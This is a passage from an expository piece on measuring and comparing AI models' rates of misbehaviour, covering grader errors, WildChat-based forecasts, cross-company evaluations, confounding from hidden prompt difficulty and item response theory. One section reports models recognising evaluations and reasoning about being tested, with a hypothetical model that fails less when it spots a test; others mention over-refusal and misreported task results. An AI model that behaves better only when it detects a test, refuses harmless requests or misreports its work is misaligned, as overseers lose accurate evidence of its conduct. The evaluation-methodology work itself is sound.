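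Because the simulation stops after one response, it also leaves out users' reactions to the new model, which random assignment would capture. OpenAI names users' adaptation to a new model's abilities as a major concern. The earlier answers in each conversation also come from the previous model, and the new model might have answered differently. The method also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

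### Comparing companies on public conversations

Companies can't run this simulation on each other's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error of the forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private traffic to 2.44 with WildChat, a modest increase given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

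A comparison between companies needs to put their models in the right order, and the average error doesn't show whether the public conversations do that. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would show less of a single kind of misbehaviour in real use. They were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected by chance but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

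*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the WildChat experiment to five OpenAI models. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misconduct most closely tied to tool use than for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello. Such conversations give a model few opportunities to misreport the results of a long task.

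Sheahan and Carroll then sent the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, whereas the companies use separate test sets. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything in the responses that it considered misaligned, without a fixed list of offences, because the companies have different rules about what their models may write. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking that an Anthropic researcher had published, based on simulated conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the published ranking from their release dates.

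Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI grader may be "marking its own homework" when it judges OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Anthropic's ranking is more reassuring, since a strong bias towards OpenAI's models should have produced a different order. But Sheahan and Carroll also point out that both rankings could mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case neither is much evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

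These results support a limited use of public prompts by buyers choosing between companies. A large gap between two models on the same WildChat prompts is a real difference on those prompts, and can't be explained by the companies having different users. It is less certain that the gap would hold for the buyer's own users. Researchers have checked WildChat only against traffic from ChatGPT, and its contributors were using older versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues don't know whether WildChat predicts the behavior of other companies' models as well, and encourage those companies to find out.

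### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both then published their findings (OpenAI, 2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

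Their largest test used a version of Claude Opus 4 to play the user and invent the setting, starting from 250 written instructions. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did. The reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most of the tests, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

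Bowman and colleagues didn't aim for precise numerical comparisons because they tested the models under different conditions. As in other adaptive tests, they started from the same instructions but gave each model different prompts. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before answering, while o3 always reasons first. Anthropic's staff also had more experience with their own models and better access to them. Both companies switched off some of their models' usual filters, and the tests used the developer interface, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude app. The researchers consider the absolute scores meaningless because the 250 instructions were fairly arbitrary, but they say clear gaps between models generally matched visible differences in behaviour.

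### Two conditions for comparing rates

Using identical prompts removes only one of the ways a comparison can be unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful, where an attack success rate is the failure rate on prompts written to provoke failures. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those quantities accurately.

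A comparison of two models can fail the test of conceptual coherence even when both receive identical prompts. This happens if the testers count any failure across many attempts for one model but make only a single attempt on the other, or if they use each company's own policy to decide what counts as unsafe. A larger sample would not help, because the two percentages would measure different things.

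Measurement validity can fail even when the definitions match. For example, a developer might accidentally include the test's prompts in the data used to train a new model. The old and new models are then tested on the same prompts, but the new model's rate no longer indicates how it would handle unfamiliar requests of the same kind. Chouldechova and colleagues add that identical procedures aren't always necessary. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition for the whole country but different materials in English and French.

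### Graders that make different mistakes on different models

Most safety tests use a program as the grader, and its mistakes can create a gap between two equally safe models. Let $\alpha$ be a model's true failure rate on the prompts. The grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Every flagged response is either an unsafe one that the grader caught, which happens with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, or a safe one that it misjudged, with probability $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. On average, the measured rate is therefore

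$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail on exactly half of the prompts and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader making different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so reporting its overall accuracy doesn't rule out such a gap.

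If the grader has the same TPR and FPR for both models, the damage is milder. The measured difference is then

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(\alpha_A-\alpha_B),$$

which is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign, provided that the grader flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones. Using one grader for every model is supposed to achieve this. Chouldechova and colleagues collect evidence that it often doesn't. Researchers found that Claude 2.1 had a particular way of responding safely that their graders often mistook for a failure, and that the mistake was rare with other models. Others have found that language models used as graders prefer their own writing, and that measured failure rates fall as responses get longer, possibly because the graders' errors depend on length.

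Changing the grader can reverse the order of two models. In one published test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a grader that followed fixed rules gave Claude Haiku a failure rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a version of ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that a measured rate fell from 96.0% to 2.7% when they switched from searching for refusal phrases to asking a language model how specific and convincing the answers were. They point out that such a disagreement doesn't by itself show which grader is wrong.

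### False alarms when failures are rare

False positives matter most for the safest models, because nearly all of their responses are safe and each one is a chance for a false alarm. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 0.1% and that the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe responses. The measured rate is

$$0.001+0.01\times0.999\approx1.1\%,$$

eleven times the true rate, and ten of every eleven flagged responses are safe. A second model that is ten times safer, with a true rate of 0.01%, would measure 1.01%. The tenfold difference has almost vanished.

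A slight difference in false alarm rates can also reverse the models' ranking. Suppose the second model instead had a true failure rate of 0.15%, but its writing style drew false alarms on only 0.9% of its safe responses. Its measured rate would be 1.05%, so it would look slightly safer than the first model even though it failed 50% more often.

Testers who know the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

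$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

But estimating the rate of a rare failure requires an extremely accurate FPR. With a measured rate of 1.1%, an FPR of 1.0% implies a true rate of about 0.1%, and an FPR of 0.9% implies about 0.2%. To estimate the FPR with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check around 10,000 safe responses for each model. It usually takes less work for people to review only the responses that the grader flagged, which would be about 1,100 out of every 100,000 here. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers publish the grader's performance for each model and apply a statistical correction where it differs.

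The rates in OpenAI's simulation are lower still. The forecast for help with violent wrongdoing matched the outcome at 15.9 cases per 100,000 responses, but the same grader produced both figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, false alarms would account for about 10 of the 15.9 cases in each. The match is good evidence that the simulation predicts what the grader will later flag, but it doesn't show whether the grader is right.

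### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each conversation came from real use or an evaluation. The copies labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of those from the simulated deployments, and at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test set in the study. Their reasoning mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

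Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In the tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that it was facing such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real use, the figure was 0.018%. According to an automated check of the reasoning, these thoughts also influenced the model's decisions more often in the conventional tests than in the simulated deployments.

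Giving every model the same prompts doesn't make the comparison fair if some models recognise the test and others don't. For instance, model A might fail on 1% of the prompts when it recognises the test and on 3% when the same requests come from real users, while model B fails on 2% either way. A would do better on the test, but an operator who chose it for that reason would get 50% more failures than with B. Prompts from real conversations reduce this risk because they contain fewer clues that they are part of a test. But Williams and colleagues measured recognition only in GPT-5.2, and another company's model could respond to clues that GPT-5.2 misses.

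## Averaging over difficulty that was not recorded

Analysts can't always send the same prompts to every model. A company can rarely pass its users' private messages to a competitor's model, and developers withdraw old models. An analyst may then have only each service's logs, with a safe or unsafe label for each response and a few recorded features of each prompt, such as its topic and language. Prompts that share those features can still differ greatly in how likely they are to draw an unsafe response. Economists have long had the same problem with wages, which depend partly on abilities that surveys don't measure, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

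### The average structural function

Let $x$ now stand for a prompt's recorded features and $u$ for its unobserved difficulty, meaning everything else about the prompt that affects the chance of failure. Model $m$ then fails on the prompt with probability $p_m(x,u)$.

Choose a reference mix, and let $G(u\mid x)$ be the distribution of unobserved difficulty among its prompts with features $x$. Averaging over that distribution gives

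$$a_m(x)=\int p_m(x,u)\,dG(u\mid x),$$

which is the failure rate that model $m$ would have on those prompts. Economists call this the average structural function, and Blundell and Powell (2003), in *Endogeneity in nonparametric and semiparametric regression models*, argue that it is a parameter of central interest. The difference between two models' functions is the average partial effect:

$$a_A(x)-a_B(x)=\int \left[p_A(x,u)-p_B(x,u)\right]dG(u\mid x).$$

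In *Nonlinear Panel Data Models*, Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) date this definition back at least to Gary Chamberlain's 1982 work. Averaging $a_m(x)$ over the features in the reference mix gives model $m$'s standardised rate.

In *Average Effects and Heterogeneity Bias*, a set of lecture notes, the unobserved part can have any number of dimensions, even infinitely many, so "unobserved difficulty" doesn't have to be a single scale from easy to hard. For a prompt, $u$ could be the entire text.

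This generality matters because different models find different prompts hard. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that a source, such as an expert or a student, had picked a specific wrong option. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 3.8% of questions in English and 22.6% in Telugu, while GPT-5.4 switched on 11.2% in English and 5.9% in Telugu. The effect of the source also varied by model. Claude switched more often for a majority's choice than for a student's guess (12.9% against 5.4%), while Google's Gemma 4 switched less often for the majority's choice (9.1% against 14.5%).

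Ravikiran and Vohra don't attribute the differences between languages to language itself, because the English and Telugu questions weren't translations of each other. But whatever made the Telugu set harder for Claude evidently didn't make it harder for GPT-5.4. (Each rate covers only the questions that the model first got right, so the sets differ somewhat between models. The questions also tested knowledge, not safety.)

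An average partial effect exists even when no single scale of difficulty fits both models. Suppose A fails on 30% of harmful requests framed as fiction and 5% of those in Telugu, while B fails on 5% of the fiction requests and 30% of the Telugu ones. If the reference mix has equal numbers of each, both models fail on 17.5% and the average partial effect is zero. If 70% of the requests are in Telugu, A fails on 12.5% and B on 22.5%, so the effect (A minus B) is −10 percentage points. Both figures are correct for their mixes, but that doesn't settle whether either one measures safety.

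### Heterogeneity bias

The logs don't contain this average directly. Among prompts with features $x$, write $F_A(u\mid x)$ for the distribution of unobserved difficulty in A's logs and $F_B(u\mid x)$ for the distribution in B's. The conditional difference splits in the same way as before:

$$\underbrace{\int \left[p_A(x,u)-p_B(x,u)\right]dF_A(u\mid x)}_{\text{average partial effect on A's prompts}}+\underbrace{\int p_B(x,u)\left[dF_A(u\mid x)-dF_B(u\mid x)\right]}_{\text{heterogeneity bias}}.$$

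The second term is the gap that B would show against itself if it answered A's prompts and then its own. If the analyst wants the effect on a different reference mix, the bias becomes

$$\int p_A(x,u)\left[dF_A-dG\right]-\int p_B(x,u)\left[dF_B-dG\right],$$

because neither model's own prompts need match the reference.

Suppose two identical models, A and B, never fail on mild prompts and fail on 40% of severe ones, but the logs don't record which prompts are severe. If 60% of A's prompts are severe and 20% of B's are, A's failure rate is $0.6\times40\%=24\%$ and B's is $0.2\times40\%=8\%$. Because the models are identical, the average partial effect is zero and the whole 16-point gap is heterogeneity bias. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points, so the gap is 10 standard errors and a significance test would strongly reject equal failure rates.

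The same bias affects settings that vary continuously. Suppose users can choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and write $t$ for the amount of reasoning and $f(u\mid t)$ for the density of unobserved difficulty among people who choose $t$. *Average Effects and Heterogeneity Bias* derives the continuous version by differentiating the observed failure rate with the product rule:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid t]=\int \frac{\partial p(t,u)}{\partial t}\,f(u\mid t)\,du+\int p(t,u)\,\frac{\partial f(u\mid t)}{\partial t}\,du.$$

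The left-hand integral is the average effect of a little more reasoning. The other integral is the bias, which would be positive if people chose longer reasoning for requests that are more likely to draw an unsafe response. Longer reasoning could then appear to make unsafe responses more common even if it makes them less common.

### When people choose their model

The bias disappears if unobserved difficulty is independent of the model given the recorded features, so that $F_A(u\mid x)=F_B(u\mid x)$. Each model's observed failure rate at $x$ is then the average of $p_m(x,u)$ over the same distribution of $u$, and the difference between the two rates is the average partial effect. Imbens and Wooldridge point out that this works whatever the shape of $p_m(x,u)$. The analyst doesn't need to know how difficulty affects failures or what $u$ contains.

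Randomly assigning prompts makes the assumption true by design. In ordinary traffic, people choose which model to use, and *Average Effects and Heterogeneity Bias* traces the problem to such choices. Its examples are consumers who know their own tastes and firms that know their own productivity. Both choose partly by how well they expect the choice to turn out, so those who choose differently also differ in unrecorded ways.

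When model A refuses a request, the user may well take it to model B. Both models' logs might then label thousands of prompts "chemistry", but B's would include many that A had already refused, which would make B look less safe than it is. The opposite bias could arise if a model with a reputation for safety attracted people who enjoy trying to break it. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the logs alone which is larger.

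A company that runs both models can partly test the assumption by having one model answer prompts from both sets of logs. If the assumption holds, that model's failure rates on the two sets should differ only by chance once the prompts are matched on recorded features. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from two periods, and found the shift in prompts described earlier. They didn't match the conversations by topic or other features, so differences in those features might explain part of the shift. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two sets of real conversations are equally difficult.

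Passing the test would not show that the two sets of logs are equally hard for every model. If one set were full of fiction and the other full of Telugu, a model that fails equally often on fiction and on Telugu would have the same failure rate on both sets, but a model that struggles only with Telugu would fail more often on the second.

### Other models' failures as a proxy

An analyst can look for a proxy for the unrecorded difficulty. One candidate is how often a third model, C, fails on each prompt. This is useful mainly when A or B is no longer available, since otherwise the analyst could send the same prompts to both.

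Suppose C never fails on the mild prompts in the example and fails on 20% of the severe ones. The analyst collects one response from C to each prompt and compares A with B separately on the prompts where C failed and where it didn't. The prompts where C failed are all severe, and A and B each fail on 40% of them. But most severe prompts are in the other group, because C usually handles them safely. In that group, A fails on 21.8% of its prompts and B on 6.7%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of A's prompts leaves a gap of 13.3 points, so the adjustment removes only 2.7 of the 16 points of bias.

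If C answers each prompt ten times, it has only an 11% chance of never failing on a severe prompt, and the remaining gap falls to 2.1 points. Sorting prompts by a proxy removes most of the bias only if the proxy measures each prompt's difficulty accurately.

Chalak (2019), in *Identification of average effects under magnitude and sign restrictions on confounding*, uses a noisy proxy in a different way. He studies the effect of education on pay, where ability is unobserved and a test score serves as its proxy. In the simplest case, with straight-line relationships and errors in the proxy that are unrelated to the choice being studied, the same argument gives the following bias for A and B:

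$$\text{bias}=\left(\bar w_A-\bar w_B\right)\times r.$$

$\bar w_A$ and $\bar w_B$ are C's failure rates on A's and B's prompts, and $r$ is the effect of difficulty on A's and B's failures divided by its effect on C's. C fails on 12% of A's prompts and 4% of B's, a difference of 8 percentage points. Severity raises A's and B's failure rates by 40 points and C's by 20, so $r=2$ and the bias is $8\times2=16$ points. This calculation recovers the whole bias even with one response per prompt, because errors in individual responses average out.

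The analyst doesn't know $r$. If the analyst assumes that A and B are at most as sensitive to difficulty as C, so that $r$ is between 0 and 1, the range for the average partial effect is 8 to 16 points, which excludes the correct value of zero. If $r$ is allowed to be as high as 3, the range is −8 to 16 points, which includes zero.

Chalak can narrow the range with outside knowledge. For instance, a ratio above 1 in his data would imply that education reduces pay, which he considers unlikely. Analysts of AI models have less basis for narrowing it, because an older model could easily be more sensitive than A and B to one kind of disguise and less sensitive to another.

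Adjusting for a proxy can also make a comparison worse. Chalak notes that it may or may not reduce the bias. Suppose that A and B are identical and fail on 40% of requests framed as fiction, 40% of those in Telugu and no others. A's prompts are 30% fiction and 10% Telugu, and B's are 10% fiction and 30% Telugu, so both models fail on 16% of their prompts and the unadjusted comparison is correct. Now suppose that C fails on every fictional request and no others. Comparing A and B only on prompts where C was safe gives failure rates of 5.7% for A and 13.3% for B. A looks 7.6 percentage points safer because the adjustment removes one of two biases that had cancelled out.

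Using several varied models as proxies would make this less likely. Item response models extend this approach by estimating difficulty from many models' responses at once. Neither method should use A's or B's own logged responses, because sorting prompts by whether A failed on them, for example, would make the groups depend on the result being compared.

### How much hidden difficulty would explain a gap?

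Without a good proxy, an analyst can still ask how different the hidden difficulty would have to be to produce the observed result. This is called a sensitivity analysis. If prompts are either mild or severe, and severity has the same effect on both models, then

$$\text{bias}=(\text{A's severe share}-\text{B's severe share})\times(\text{failure rate on severe}-\text{failure rate on mild}).$$

Suppose A's failure rate is 5.7 points higher than B's on prompts with the same recorded features. With failure rates of 0% and 40% on mild and severe prompts, a difference of $5.7/0.40\approx14$ points in the severe share would produce the whole gap. The answer changes with the assumed effect of severity:

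| Severe prompts fail more often by | Difference in severe share that produces a 5.7-point gap |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 57 points |
| 20 points | 28.5 points |
| 40 points | 14 points |
| 80 points | 7 points |

If the share of severe prompts were 10 percentage points higher for A than for B, and severity added 40 points to the failure rate, this unrecorded difference would account for 4 points of the gap, and A would still be worse by 1.7 points. If the share were 20 points higher, A would be safer than B by 2.3 points.

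Whether a 14-point difference is plausible depends on where the prompts came from. In the original example, the recorded shares of adversarial prompts differed by 40 points, so an unrecorded difference of 14 points between two companies' test sets doesn't seem unlikely. A difference that large between two random samples of the same company's traffic in the same week would be very surprising. Chalak cites a slogan from the economist Edward Leamer for this approach, "the mapping is the message", meaning that readers can see which assumption leads to which conclusion and judge the assumptions for themselves.

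Conversely, bounds give the range of average partial effects compatible with the data and a stated set of assumptions. Without any assumptions, they are almost useless. In the example with failure rates of 24% for A and 8% for B, each model could fail on anywhere from none to all of the other's prompts. On a reference mix with equal numbers of both sets of prompts, A's failure rate would be between 12% and 62% and B's between 4% and 54%, so the average partial effect would be between −42 and 58 points. When each prompt has gone to only one model, the range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

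Assumptions narrow the range, but the narrower range is only as believable as the assumptions. If neither model fails on any prompt with a probability above 40%, the range shrinks to between −12 and 28 points. For A's own prompts, an analyst might also assume that the severe share is 0 to 10 points higher than B's. The bias is then between 0 and 4 points, and the average partial effect is between 12 and 16. These bounds miss the true effect, which is zero, because the true severe shares differ by 40 points.

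### Following users who try both models

Some people use more than one model, and if the logs identify users, researchers can compare each person's results across models. This removes the effect of personal traits that stay the same, such as skill at writing jailbreaks. Economists call repeated observations of the same people "panel data."

*Average and Quantile Effects in Nonseparable Panel Models* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues, 2009) shows what can be learned from such data without assuming a formula for the outcomes. Its main condition, time homogeneity, is that the distribution of unobserved influences stays the same over time for people with the same history of choices. The paper compares this to time being randomly assigned. For AI users, the condition means that a person's messages to A and to B are equally difficult on average. It fails if people send a request to A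 first and send it to B only if A refuses.

If the condition holds, the average partial effect for people who used both models is the average of each person's failure rate on A minus their failure rate on B. The data contain no such comparison for people who used only one model. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the bounds on the effect for everyone are then as wide as the share of people who used only one model. Suppose 30% of users try both models, 45% use only A and 25% use only B. Those who try both have a failure rate of 6% on A and 9% on B, while the rate is 5% for A-only users and 10% for B-only users. The average effect for those who tried both is −3 points, but for all users it could be anywhere from −46 to 24 points, a range of 70 points.

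A standard regression with a separate intercept for each user obscures this gap in the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that it also weights switchers unequally, giving more weight to those who divide their messages more evenly between the models. Suppose one person sends five of ten messages to each model and fares 10 points better with A, while another sends one message to A and nine to B and fares 2 points worse with A. (These are assumed to be their true effects, since ten messages would be far too few to estimate them.) The plain average is 4 points in A's favor, but the regression gives the first person 2.8 times the weight of the second, so its estimate is 6.8 points in A's favor.

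#### A known coefficient and an unknown average

A formula for the failure probability can help fill in the missing comparisons. The most common one is the fixed-effects logit, in which the log-odds of failure for user $i$ are

$$\alpha_i+\beta\times[\text{the model is A}].$$

The number $\alpha_i$ represents everything constant about the user and their prompts, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the gap between A and B in log-odds. If a user sends one message to each model, the chance that only A fails, divided by the chance that only B fails, is

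$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+\beta}}{e^{\alpha_i}}=e^{\beta}.$$

The user's own term cancels. If only A failed for 60 users and only B failed for 22, the ratio is 2.7 and $\beta$, its natural logarithm, is about 1, however much the users differ. Econometricians call $\beta$ identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine it exactly.

But the same data may not identify the average partial effect, because the effect of $\beta$ on a probability depends on $\alpha_i$. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% failure probability to 73%, but a 0.1% failure probability to only 0.27%. To average over users, the analyst needs to know how $\alpha_i$ is distributed, and a few yes-or-no outcomes per user give little information about that.

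Consider users who sent two messages to A and none to B. A failed on 20% of the messages, and 8% of the users had two failures. Two quite different groups of users fit these figures:

| | Users | Failure rate on A | Failure rate on B if $\beta=1$ | Average partial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Half have a 40% chance of failure with A, and half never have one | 20% | 9.8% | 10.2 points |
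| Second possibility | 94% have a 15% chance of failure with A, and 6% practically always have one | 20% | 11.6% | 8.4 points |

Adding more users would never distinguish these possibilities if each sent only two messages. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Laage (2021) explain the general problem in *Identification and Estimation of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models*. With $T$ observations per person, the number of failures can take $T+1$ values, and their shares must add up to one, so the data provide only $T$ independent facts about an entire distribution.

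The two possibilities in the table are also the extremes, so the average partial effect for these users must be between 8.4 and 10.2 points. With one message per user, it could have been anywhere from 0 to 11.6. The range usually narrows this quickly. Davezies and colleagues prove that, if the recorded features change the log-odds by no more than about 0.69 over time, the maximum width of the bounds shrinks by a factor of four with each further observation per person. In special cases, only one value is possible. For example, if only 4% of the users had two failures, every user must have the same 20% chance of failure, and the effect would be exactly 11.6 points.

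These narrow ranges depend heavily on the formula. It assumes A has the same disadvantage in log-odds for every user, so A can't be worse for people who write fiction and better for people who write in Telugu. Without the formula, the bounds for users who tried only A would be 100 points wide. Ravikiran and Vohra's results suggest that such differences between models are real, so a shared $\beta$ is a strong assumption.

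Later work finds the same problem in related settings. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) shows that the average structural function is generally only partly identified when earlier outcomes affect later ones, even if the coefficients are known. *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* (2023) covers choices that may depend on earlier outcomes, as when someone switches models after a refusal. For each coefficient compatible with the data, it uses linear optimisation to find the smallest and largest possible average effects.

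An assumption that restricts how users differ can identify the average exactly. *Identification and estimation of partial effects in nonlinear semiparametric panel models* (Liu, Poirier and Shiu, 2025) assumes in effect that people's unobserved traits are related to their choices only through some summary of those choices. For AI users, a simple summary could be the share of their messages that they send to A. Users with the same share would then be equally difficult on average, regardless of the order in which they used the models. Users who send everything to A still provide no results for B, so the analyst has to extrapolate from those who use both.

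### Average effects and log-odds

Hidden difficulty also matters when there is no confounding at all, because averaging changes effects differently on different scales. Suppose two prompts are equally common and both models receive both:

| | Model B: log-odds | Model B: failure probability | Model A: log-odds | Model A: failure probability | Partial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | −4 | 1.8% | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
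| Second prompt | 0 | 50.0% | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| Average failure probability | −1.05 | 25.9% | −0.45 | 38.9% | 13.0 points |

The average partial effect is 13.0 points. An analyst might instead calculate the effect for a prompt of average difficulty, although neither model received such a prompt. Its log-odds of failure are −2 for B and −1 for A, which give failure probabilities of 11.9% and 26.9%. The effect for that prompt is therefore 15.0 points.

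The gap in log-odds also changes, from 1 for each prompt to 0.60 between the two average failure rates. Epidemiologists call this noncollapsibility. It arises because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds, and it would occur even in a perfect randomised trial.

This makes changes in log-odds hard to interpret. If an analyst starts recording which prompt each response answers and the estimated log-odds gap grows from 0.60 to 1, the growth isn't evidence that the earlier comparison was unfair. The average partial effect is 13.0 points either way. Two test sets could also give different log-odds gaps for the same pair of models only because one contains a wider range of difficulty.

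The probit, a close relative of the logit, has an exact formula for this shrinkage. Suppose a model fails when $\beta x+u+e$ is above zero, where $e$ is random variation between attempts with a standard normal distribution, and $x$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. (Leave out any constant for simplicity.) For a given $u$, the failure probability is $\Phi(\beta x+u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If $u$ is also normal, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent of $x$, then $u+e$ has variance $1+\sigma^2$. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

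$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

An analyst who doesn't observe $u$ therefore estimates $\beta/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ instead of $\beta$. The estimate is 71% of $\beta$ when $\sigma=1$ and 45% when $\sigma=2$.

This shrinkage causes no trouble for the average partial effect, because the smaller coefficient gives the right average. According to *Unobserved Heterogeneity and Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2005), a chapter by Jeffrey Wooldridge, economists sometimes cite the shrinkage as a case where an omission that is harmless in a linear model causes trouble in a nonlinear one. Suppose the constant for B is −2, $\beta=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$. The average failure rates are $\Phi(-2/\sqrt2)=7.9\%$ for B and $\Phi(-1.5/\sqrt2)=14.4\%$ for A, a difference of 6.6 points before rounding. At average difficulty, the rates are 2.3% and 6.7%, a difference of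 4.4 points. The average effect is larger here than the effect at average difficulty, whereas in the two-prompt example it was smaller.

Imbens and Wooldridge describe a case with the opposite problem to the fixed-effects logit. In a probit where $u$ is independent of the model and has an unknown distribution, nobody has shown that the data identify $\beta$, but the average partial effect is the difference between the two failure rates. They suggest that economists' usual focus on coefficients may be "wrong-headed".

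The coefficient can even have the wrong sign when the difference between A and B varies between prompts. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) show in *Control Function and Related Methods* that an average partial effect need not have the same sign as the average coefficient. Suppose one prompt has log-odds of failure of −6 for B and −4 for A, and another, equally common, has log-odds of 0 for B and −1 for A. A's log-odds are 2 higher on the first prompt and 1 lower on the second, so they are 0.5 higher on average. But switching from B to A would raise the failure probability by only 1.6 percentage points on the first prompt and lower it by 23.1 on the second, so the overall failure rate would fall by 10.8 points.

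## Estimating prompt difficulty from the models' responses

One extra model's failures are a noisy guide to which prompts are hard. Failures from dozens of models on the same prompts are a better guide. A prompt that nearly every model fails is probably hard, and a model that responds safely to most hard prompts is probably safe. Item response theory, a family of methods that psychologists developed for scoring exams, estimates the difficulty of the prompts and the safety of the models together.

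### Scores, difficulty and discrimination

Treat each model as a test-taker, each prompt as an exam question and a safe response as a correct answer. In the version that researchers mostly use for safety tests, the chance that model $m$ responds safely to prompt $j$ is

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that model $m$ fails on prompt $j$ is $\sigma(a_j(b_j-\theta_m))$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's latent safety score, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty on the same scale, $a_j$ sets how sharply the probability changes with the difference between them, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. A model whose score equals a prompt's difficulty fails on it half the time.

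The prompt's discrimination, $a_j$, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. With a discrimination of 1, a model two units above the difficulty fails 11.9% of the time and a model two units below fails 88.1% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, those figures become 1.8% and 98.2%.

A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every prompt the same discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on eight safety benchmarks. The estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and a standard test rejected the simpler version on all eight. But the simpler version scored better on seven of them under a criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters, so the evidence for separate discriminations is mixed.

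### How the estimates are made

If an analyst knew every prompt's $a_j$ and $b_j$, finding a model's score would be easy. Let $x_{mj}$ equal 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The likeliest score is the $\theta$ at which the model's safe responses, weighted by discrimination, match what the formula predicts:

$$\sum_j a_j\left[x_{mj}-P_j(\theta)\right]=0.$$

If the analyst knew the scores instead, fitting an S-shaped curve to each prompt's responses would give its difficulty and discrimination. The analyst knows neither, so the usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the scores as draws from a standard normal distribution with density $\phi$ and averages over them:

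$$L=\prod_m\int\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_{mj}}\left[1-P_j(\theta)\right]^{1-x_{mj}}\phi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

A computer searches for the difficulties and discriminations that maximize $L$, then calculates each model's score from that model's responses.

The search can go wrong when there are few models. Suppose the 90 safest models respond safely to a prompt and all the others fail. A steeper curve always fits such a prompt better, so the prompt's estimated discrimination grows without limit. Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models for 5,255 prompts.

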